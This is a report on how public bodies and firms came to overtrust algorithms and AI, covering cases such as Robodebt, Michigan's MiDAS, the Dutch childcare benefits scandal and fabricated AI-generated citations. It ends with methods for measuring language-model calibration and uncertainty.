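The Algemene Rekenkamer's annual report on the justice ministry, *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), covers iTrechter, an algorithm that the police use to look for suspicious behavior in data from cameras and other sensors. The auditors looked at how a highway team uses it. Cameras read the license plates of passing cars, and iTrechter compares the data with profiles of criminal behavior. When it finds a match, called a *hit*, officers decide whether to act on it. A hit alone does not entitle them to use their police powers.

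The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor has to approve every profile before use, no profile may run for more than a year, and the team often discusses the profiles with the people who build them. But the police had not carried out a legally required privacy assessment, and the software, which they have been planning to replace for five years, is so old that it could break down beyond repair.

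The police also do not track how many hits officers follow up, or how many of those led to a finding. The highway team improves its profiles from experience, but mostly with hits its officers chose to pursue. If officers followed up 50 hits out of 1,000 and found something in 20, the team would know little about the other 950.

An agency can therefore control most of the risks on an auditor's list and still not know whether its system works. This is not a clear sign of overtrust, because officers who look for further evidence before acting on a hit can reasonably use a less accurate system than officers who stop every car it flags.

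### Empty posts and missing records in the United States

American auditors examined the Pentagon and the tax service in autumn 2026, and reported more on staffing and records than on accuracy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, reviews the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" program, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and a new strategy called for faster adoption. But Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office running the program had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions. GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025.

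Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council coordinating the program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during this time they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. For example, while the Air Force was setting up its own rules, it struggled to learn how others managed their AI systems.

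GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that none of the project's requirements matched the program's principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These findings suggest that if a system became less accurate, the people responsible might not find out, though they don't show that any Pentagon system identified the wrong target or gave bad advice.

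The IRS, the US tax service, uses AI to select tax returns for examination and to answer taxpayers' questions. Its inspector general reviewed five uses that could seriously affect people. IRS staff said they had checked the quality of the data, but Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that four of the five uses had no testing documents. Managers agreed that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made this a priority. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS uses AI in hundreds of ways and had not yet assessed the risks of some. The agency accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

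Staff may have run the tests despite the missing documents, and all five systems could be accurate. But if test results exist only in an employee's memory, the organization loses them when that employee leaves. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support or develop AI tools. The agencies in GAO's April procurement review had a similar weakness, because they did not require staff to record what they had learned.

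The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration said the IRS should develop a way to measure the accuracy of the chat tools in its collection service, according to Glover (2026) in *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*. Cohn (2026) notes in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that wrong answers could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns.

The IRS already has some of the evidence it needs to evaluate the models that select returns for examination. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, many examinations end with no change to the tax owed, and the inspector general suggested using the results to improve the models. The IRS would learn much less about returns the models wrongly passed over, because it seldom examines them.

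Good documentation also does not prove that a system works. Researchers had published OXREC's formula and the results of its Dutch test, and every probation report that used the score stated it. The inspectorate called the service transparent about its use of algorithms. The service also used three other scores for men suspected or convicted of sex offenses. It had no evidence that anyone had tested two of them on Dutch data, yet the inspectors found no defects in the code for any of the three. An auditor who read only the published studies would have wrongly suspected those two scores rather than OXREC.

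The sex-offense scores could still predict badly in the Netherlands, and their labels can be misleading. According to its developers, one score's "high" category begins at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while OXREC's begins at 50% for general reoffending. The software for the sex-offense scores doesn't show officers percentages, so they could easily assume "high" means the same thing in both.

### Hospitals with and without the means to test

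Hospitals can check a prediction sooner than most public bodies. A probation service has to wait two years to learn whether a two-year prediction was right, while a hospital usually knows within days whether a patient has developed *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The result is also in the hospital's own records, so its ability to check predictions depends mainly on whether it has people who can do the analysis.

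Epic, a large American vendor of electronic health records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), at the University of Michigan's hospital, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported one between 0.76 and 0.83.

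Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33%. Only 12% of the alerts would have been right, so a doctor would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In 183 of the sepsis cases it caught, the patient had not received antibiotics promptly, so an alert might have helped.

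The Michigan study covered only one hospital system, and Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to local patients, which it said hospitals should do before using it. But a hospital needs someone who can measure the model's errors to know whether it needs tuning and whether the tuning has worked. A hospital that accepted Epic's figures would have expected the model to perform much better than it did in the Michigan study.

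In 2022 Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, according to Ross (2022) in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Later research on the original model suggested another reason to doubt the vendor's figures. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only the scores it gave before doctors had recognized sepsis. Much of its apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. A hospital could therefore receive many correct alerts and still learn little that its doctors did not already know.

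The history of the sepsis model supports local testing, but not all hospitals do it. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from the company that supplied their electronic health records, 61% said they had tested their models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias.

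Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built some of their own, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory that organizations learn to judge outside technology partly by developing their own. Money probably matters too, because profitable hospitals can afford analysts and members of a health system can share them, but the survey cannot separate these explanations.

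The survey also cannot show that the hospitals that did not test their models overtrusted them, since their doctors may have ignored most of the alerts. The 61% figure may also be too favorable, because hospitals reported on themselves, and one that looked at a few dozen patients could give the same answer as one that studied 38,000 stays. Hospitals that already have analysts can most easily follow Epic's advice to train the sepsis model locally. A small independent hospital with a thin margin may have to use the model untested or do without it, unless another institution tests it on similar patients.

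## Case histories of public-sector failures

A small hospital may leave a model untested because nobody there knows how to test it, while other organizations avoid testing because they would rather not know the result. Outsiders can't easily tell which is the reason, since the errors continue either way, but the remedies differ. An office that can't evaluate its software needs experts, training or a trustworthy outside test. If its managers would ignore a bad result, these will not help much, and somebody else needs the power to stop the system.

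If an organization missed errors only because it lacked the skill to find them, it should have investigated once someone else pointed them out. Ignorance is a poor explanation if the organization instead ignored, disputed or hid the warning.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients based on a calculation that was often wrong. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic and no AI. People on benefits reported their income every two weeks, while the tax office held a total for the year. The Department of Human Services divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported, the department assumed they had hidden income and left them to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

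Suppose someone has no income for half a year and claims benefits, then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight:

| | First 13 fortnights, on benefits | Last 13 fortnights, in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

This person reported everything correctly, but averaging makes it look as if they hid A$13,000 while on benefits. The method works only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and people who move on and off benefits rarely do.

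Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

Some evidence suggests that officials did not understand what they were doing. The department's original proposal, in June 2014, did not identify the law as an obstacle, according to the Law Society Journal. But in November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised a second department, Social Services, against the proposed averaging. Tribunal members later rejected the method in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. By the end of 2016 the scheme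 also faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the official inquiry into robodebt, had expected to find out how a "patently unreliable" method became government policy. Her preface, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes rushed work, little interest in whether the scheme was legal, dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis, and public servants who went to great lengths to help ministers find savings. In September 2017, lawyers at Social Services sought advice to justify the averaging when others were already questioning whether it was lawful, according to *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023). The Goulburn Post reports that the inquiry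 also found a minister had defended the debts with accuracy statistics he knew could not be right.

The organization running Robodebt therefore clearly had reasons not to check its results. Any payroll clerk could have seen the problem by comparing a few averages with real payslips. But if staff had obtained payslips before demanding money, the scheme would have cost far more to run and produced far fewer debts, so the savings ministers wanted depended on skipping this step.

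The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, examined the Robodebt scheme in 2017 but left doubts about its legality out of the published report. Royal commissioner Catherine Holmes later found that this gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times. In November 2019 the government said it would stop raising debts based only on averaging, and the Federal Court ruled against the scheme the same month. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

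### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency bought its system, MiDAS, from private companies, so it is a better example of a buyer depending on a vendor than Robodebt, which the Australian government designed itself. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers'. When the two conflicted, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire, often to an account the person no longer used, and recorded fraud if the person didn't reply in time. It also spread earnings evenly over a three-month period, so people who had worked for only part of that time could appear to have hidden income, as in Robodebt.

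MiDAS made fraud findings without human review from October 1, 2013, to August 7, 2015. The agency has acknowledged that it falsely accused about 20,000 people this way, according to Government Technology. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the software flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in roughly the same period, and that 93% of the cases the state reviewed were wrong. Some innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17 (2016).

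Employees had played some part in about 28,000 further cases, but in the first months of 2017 the agency still reversed about 47.5% of those it reviewed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The gap between 93% and 47.5% doesn't measure how much human involvement helped, because the cases may have differed in other ways.

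Lack of capacity is a more plausible explanation here than in Australia. The agency was replacing old software, and its staff had a backlog. In September 2014, CSG, a consulting firm on the project, reported that a third of the workload came from old cases. Some automated findings concerned claims from as far back as 2007, whose records the agency had converted from another format.

However, with an error rate this high, the agency could have discovered that something was wrong without experts, by picking 20 findings at random and asking experienced staff to decide those cases afresh. The staff should have found 18 or 19 errors. Even if they had noticed only a quarter of the errors, there was only about a 1 in 200 chance that they would have found none. The review might have taken a few days.

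The agency also had a financial reason not to look, because Michigan law allowed penalties of four times the amount a person had supposedly obtained by fraud. This does not prove that managers kept MiDAS running for the money. Michigan held no inquiry comparable to Australia's, so much less evidence exists about what its officials knew. The agency ended the fully automated findings after claimants sued and local journalists spent months reporting on false accusations. It then promised employees would double-check the software's findings.

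### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance toward childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, its benefits office used a statistical model, trained on past applications, to score new ones by how likely they were to contain errors. Employees examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being shown the reasons for the scores. For some years, the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory.

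Most of the harm came from how the office treated parents after their applications were selected. If parents had missed a small payment or could not produce a document, the office often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the office refused many of them affordable repayment plans because it had classed them as fraudulent or grossly negligent. It had begun these harsh recoveries years before it introduced the model. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected and has since recognized more than 40,000 as victims.

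The office could not see why an application had scored highly, which limited what its staff could check. But they did not need to understand the model to see that families were losing a year's support over minor mistakes. In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority warned in a memo that the office had acted unlawfully toward one group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman criticized the office's treatment of the same group that year. The office did not follow the lawyer's advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020.

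Ministers and members of parliament had demanded tough action on fraud, so the office had a political reason to continue. It also had legal backing, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the practice of reclaiming everything until October 2019, when the court changed its interpretation of the law. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

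Even a perfectly accurate risk score would not have protected these families from a rule that punished small mistakes so heavily. The scandal is strong evidence that an agency can use a discriminatory model for years and ignore warnings about how it treats people. It is weaker evidence of overtrust in AI, because the office might have ruined many of the same families without a model.

### Deloitte's invented references

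The cases from 2025 and 2026 involve generative AI, and many of the errors would have been quick to check. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review the IT system behind its penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Deloitte's final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist. The report also attributed an invented quotation to the judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the case in which the Federal Court ruled against Robodebt.

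Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Australian Department of Finance later released. Deloitte's staff had given AI tools a list of sources and draft citations, and asked the tools to complete the citations in the right style. They had also used AI to shorten a summary of the Amato case. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking AI output against the sources. A review corrected some errors but missed others.

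The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, came close to finding the problem. Emails it released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues" three days before the date on the final report. Nine of them were broken links in the footnotes. Six of these links had a stray space in the web address, but the other three led to pages that could not be found. Somebody at the department had therefore noticed that some links failed, but treated this as a formatting problem.

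Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, spotted the errors after publication and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). Rudge knew the field well enough to be suspicious, but confirming the problem did not take expertise. The department later checked each reference and marked several works as nonexistent or impossible to find. Checking the final report's roughly 140 footnotes at five minutes each would have taken less than 12 hours and, at A$200 an hour, cost about A$2,300, or half a percent of the contract price.

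Deloitte failed even though it had the skills to do this check. Its chief executive admitted in an apology (Deloitte, 2025) that staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Skipping such work saves a firm money, but nothing in the released letters suggests that anyone at Deloitte knew about the false references before publication.

In response to the first warning, Deloitte told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on August 22 that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, a journalist asked about the invented quotation, which was in the main text. According to a second set of emails from the department, it also complained that nobody had told it that generative AI was the cause. The department had approved AI for analyzing computer code but did not know about its use for citations. It demanded that Deloitte return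 the final payment of A$97,587.11.

Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings, and there is no evidence that they led the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to a wrong decision. But the document still needed corrections after a review under the firm's chief risk officer and a corrected version in September. The department replaced it again on February 3, 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

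### A football match that never took place

On October 16, 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on November 6. It acted mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police, who said the visiting fans posed an unusual risk. In a report for the group's next meeting, on October 24, the police mentioned a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham in November 2023. There had been no such match. An employee had searched with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and nobody had checked the answer.

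The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, which came eight days before the October 24 report, but other AI-generated claims may have played a part. On October 9, the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale. According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, the police reply the next day included questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. The group later used the October 24 report to reconsider the ban, and left it in place.

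Anyone with a list of past fixtures could have checked the West Ham match in a minute. To check the claims about Amsterdam, the police already had official Dutch reports and a contact in the Dutch police. The force also had an intelligence unit whose job included validating such material. But *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found that some of the material had not passed through the unit and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight inaccuracies in the police report. In one, the police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

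Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. The officers had come to see the visiting fans as the main danger, so claims that supported this view did not seem odd to them. He found no evidence that antisemitism, political interference or malign intent had influenced individual officers. Neither incapacity nor a wish to deceive fits this case well. Some of the errors may have had nothing to do with AI. The police wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, when the true number was 1,200. The Dutch police said they had mentioned the 5,000 figure in connection with a different match, in Paris.

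The advisory group could also have caught the errors. The members of parliament criticized it for not challenging the police when the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. They did not rule out political influence on the group, which included councillors who had campaigned against the match. A group that wants a certain conclusion has little reason to question evidence for it.

The force's leaders did not know how much their staff relied on AI. The chief constable twice told parliament that AI was not the source of the invented match, first attributing it to "social media scraping" and then to a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on January 12, 2026. The committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, because colleagues had not told him about Copilot, but it criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity." The force had not authorized the employee's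 use of Copilot, so a review of its approved AI systems would have missed that use.

The force has since suspended Copilot and announced special training, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Training may make staff more wary of invented facts, but it will not necessarily make them question a claim they want to believe. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), said it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. It has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

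### Policies with false citations

South Africa published a draft national policy on AI on April 10, 2026, and withdrew it on April 26. At least 10% of the academic sources in its reference list were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that the draft included AI-generated citations without proper verification (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026).

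The Cabinet had approved the policy before publication (Nozulela, 2026), but journalists at News24 found the false sources, according to ITWeb. A ministry official could have done the same in an afternoon. If 10% of the references in a long list are false, someone who looks up 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^30). At five minutes each, this takes two and a half hours. The department could have done this without knowing how language models work, by making someone responsible for looking up the references.

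Malatsi called the episode a serious failure of quality control and promised to hold those responsible to account. The quick withdrawal suggests that the department had not known about the false sources and had no strong reason to defend them. It also had little choice, because anyone with an internet connection could confirm that the sources were false. By contrast, a benefits office that wrongly accuses someone of fraud can dispute that person's account for years.

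Other governments have made similar mistakes. In 2025 journalists found citations to nonexistent studies in a White House report on children's health, and invented sources in an education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments.

### Amsterdam tests a model and abandons it

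Amsterdam tried to find the errors in its system before relying on it. Its welfare department developed Smart Check, a model that used 15 pieces of data to decide which applications for social assistance deserved investigation. An employee then checked the model's choice, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. When early tests showed bias, the city revised the model and tried the new version on real applications from April to July 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Pulitzer Center.

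Other public bodies had not even tested their models for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that Rotterdam had never tested whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

Amsterdam invested "a vast amount of time and money" in Smart Check, according to the Pulitzer Center. Most of this went into building the model, so another city could test a finished product for less. But the city would still need staff who could compare errors between groups, caseworkers to decide cases independently, and time to run a trial. A small town might reasonably decide that a fraud model isn't worth this expense.

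The expertise didn't produce a usable model, but it shortened the time Amsterdam relied on a bad one. The pilot lasted about four months, while Michigan let MiDAS make fraud findings without human review for 22 months. Amsterdam could stop more easily because it had called the project a pilot and planned to decide afterward whether the new method was better. It also disclosed several versions of the model and data on its performance, so outsiders could check the city's conclusions.

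Experts disagreed about the project. According to another Pulitzer Center page, a critic who had seen the plans told journalists that the project had "fundamental" and "unfixable" problems, while the consultant who managed the pilot was proud of it. The pilot gave the city evidence it could use to settle the disagreement.

Amsterdam also had good reasons to examine Smart Check closely. It had presented the system as an attempt to use AI fairly, and the childcare benefits scandal had shown Dutch officials the consequences they could face for a discriminatory system. A city with the same experts but a budget that depended on catching more fraud might have continued using it. We therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from that of motive in this case. We also can't conclude that applicants fared better afterward, because the caseworkers who took over may have had biases of their own.

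### Failures that nobody recorded

People learned about these failures because a court, a journalist or an academic found them, or, in Amsterdam's case, because the city published its results. Other failures may still be hidden, since the Dutch probation service's risk score, OXREC, went wrong for years before inspectors examined its code. Nobody knows how many public bodies run similar systems well, either. These case histories can therefore help explain how overtrust happens, but they are not a basis for estimating how common it is.

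These case histories also overrepresent errors that outsiders can easily check. Anyone can search for a book that does not exist, so false citations make up a large share of the known failures of generative AI. Few people could notice if a model left an important fact out of a summary in a confidential case file. In August 2026, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work. A detective in Derbyshire was under investigation over allegations that a chatbot had produced case paperwork, and several rape convictions were under review, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026).

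The evidence about motive is uneven too. Holmes's inquiry into Robodebt held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses and could compel officials to hand over documents. Investigators with less power may see only that an office did not check its system, which looks like incapacity. Robodebt may look more like a case of motive than MiDAS does partly because Australia investigated it more thoroughly.

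Hindsight also makes these cases hard to judge, because an inquiry that starts from a known disaster will naturally focus on the warnings that were right. Every large organization receives complaints and legal warnings, and some turn out to be mistaken. To judge whether officials should have acted on the warnings, one would also need to know how many similar ones they received about systems that worked.

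Researchers could avoid part of this selection by drawing systems at random from public registers of algorithms, including systems that nobody has complained about, and testing each on a sample of real cases. They would miss unapproved tools such as the Copilot search in Birmingham, but could begin to estimate how often public bodies rely on systems that don't work.

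## How a model can estimate and state its own uncertainty

Testing a random sample of cases shows how often a system is wrong overall, but a caseworker also needs to know which of today's outputs to check. Many AI models can indicate how likely an output is to be wrong, with a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not sure", or a refusal to answer. Staff can read this *stated uncertainty* without a statistician, but they can't tell from it alone whether it is accurate.

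### Calibration and discrimination

*Model calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about benefit rules with 90% confidence and gets 700 right. A calibrated model would have got 900 right, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points. That gap can change whether an office should check the answers. Suppose an error costs the office €300, a check costs €40, and reviewers catch every error. At the stated error rate of 10%, a check prevents €30 in losses on average, so it isn't worth making. At the true error rate of 30%, it prevents €90, which is more than the €40 it costs.

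*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes such gaps across all levels of confidence. Researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

If the same model also gave 60% confidence to another 1,000 answers and 600 of those were right, the second group has no gap, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

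The *Brier score* grades every answer separately. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The 1,000 answers with 90% confidence score 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25. The model would have done equally well by stating 50% every time. If it had stated 70%, it would have scored 0.21, and no other single figure would have scored better. For a model that is right with probability *p* and states confidence *q*:

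average Brier score = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so stating one's true confidence gives the best expected result. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing which answers to check. For example, three models might answer the same 1,000 questions and each get 700 right. Model A states 70% confidence in every answer. Model B states 95% confidence in 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 32.5% in the other 400, of which 130 are right. Model C divides its answers into the same two groups but states 99% and 90% confidence.

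| | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Errors among the 400 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.21 | about 120 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.12 | 270 |
| Model C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 270 |

Models B and C have good *discrimination*, the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Model A has none, so an office with time to check 400 answers has to pick them at random. Model C's percentages are badly wrong, but if the office checked the 400 answers with the lowest confidence, it would still find more than twice as many errors as with model A. The AUC, which researchers used to test OXREC, can also measure discrimination. Here it is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for model A and 0.86 for models B and C.

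### The model's own probabilities

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Using these probabilities to measure confidence requires the least extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. If a model must answer a question with A, B, C or D and gives B a probability of 0.8, its confidence in B is 80%.

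Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to make these probabilities well calibrated. It rewards a model for giving high probability to text that people wrote. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model gave too much probability to a large class of statements, scaling those probabilities down would improve its training score, so training tends to remove the excess. The paper also reproduces an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites similar evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

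Few tasks in a benefits office are multiple-choice. When a model writes freely, each probability applies to a particular wording. A model might write "You must reply by March 14" 45% of the time and "The deadline is March 14" another 45%. The date then has a probability of 90%, but each sentence has only 45%. Longer text also has a lower probability. If a letter has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the whole letter has a probability of about 37%, even if every fact in it is right. The office also needs access to the probabilities, which a finished product such as a chatbot may not display.

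### Confidence in words or numbers

Anyone can ask a chatbot to add a percentage to its answer, which is easy to read. But the ​model generates that percentage as text, like the rest of the answer, and it need not match the model's internal probabilities or how often the model is right. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence varied even between answers that meant the same thing. A caseworker who asked about a deadline twice could get the same date with two different percentages.

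Training can also inflate stated confidence. Companies train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A plausible but invented answer can therefore earn a higher reward than "I don't know." Nobody can check whether words such as "probably" are calibrated without first deciding what percentage they stand for. Even an accurate figure helps only if readers act on it, which has to be tested in separate experiments.

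### Agreement across repeated answers

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

*Semantic entropy* turns the disagreement into a number. Software puts the same question to the model several times, and usually a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then:

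semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of *p* × log₂ *p*)

If ten answers all have the same meaning, their entropy is 0. If five give one date, three another and two a third, the entropy is about 1.5, and if all ten give different dates, it is about 3.3. The groups depend on meaning, so two sentences that give March 14 as the deadline count as the same answer, and differences in wording don't raise the entropy. However, generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the second model, which groups the answers, can make mistakes.

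Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simpler version on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The published scores imply these results:

| Model | Right, one attempt | Wrong, one attempt | Right, with the agreement check | Wrong, with the agreement check |
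|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but only a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined about a third of the questions without the check. It also removed some right answers from every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13 for Grok 4.

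The remaining errors were those where both answers seemed to agree. Repeating a question cannot reveal a mistake that a model makes consistently. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials and never gave the correct answer, 1. A model that learned a benefit rule before the law changed might give the old rule all ten times, so the entropy of its answers would be 0.

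### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses cases that an organization has already decided to turn a model's probabilities into a short list of possible answers. It comes with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. Suppose a model classifies households as single, couple or shared, and the office wants the right category on the list at least 90% of the time:

1. The office takes 99 past claims that caseworkers have decided and that played no part in training the model.
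2. For each claim, it subtracts the probability that the model gave the correct category from 1. A high result means the model did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.8.
4. For each new claim, it lists every category with a result of 0.8 or less, which means every category with a probability of at least 20%.

If the model assigns a claim probabilities of 75% for single, 22% for couple and 3% for shared, the list contains single and couple, and the claim can go to a caseworker. If it assigns 95% to single, the list contains only single.

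This works even with a poor model, which produces longer lists. But the new claims must resemble the old ones, and the caseworkers must have decided the old ones correctly. The 90% is also an average over all claims and over all the samples of 99 the office could have drawn. Suppose half the claims get two-entry lists that always contain the right category, and the other half get one-entry lists. The one-entry lists could be wrong 20% of the time without breaking the guarantee, and an office that acted on them automatically would then make twice as many errors as it expected. Letters and summaries are harder to handle this way because they have no short list of possible answers.

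### Abstention

A model *abstains* when it declines to answer or passes a case to a person because its confidence is too low. Someone has to set the threshold, and the office needs staff to handle the cases the model passes on.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. But the newer model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered. The questions were difficult, but the results show that a model can decline often and still be unreliable when it answers.

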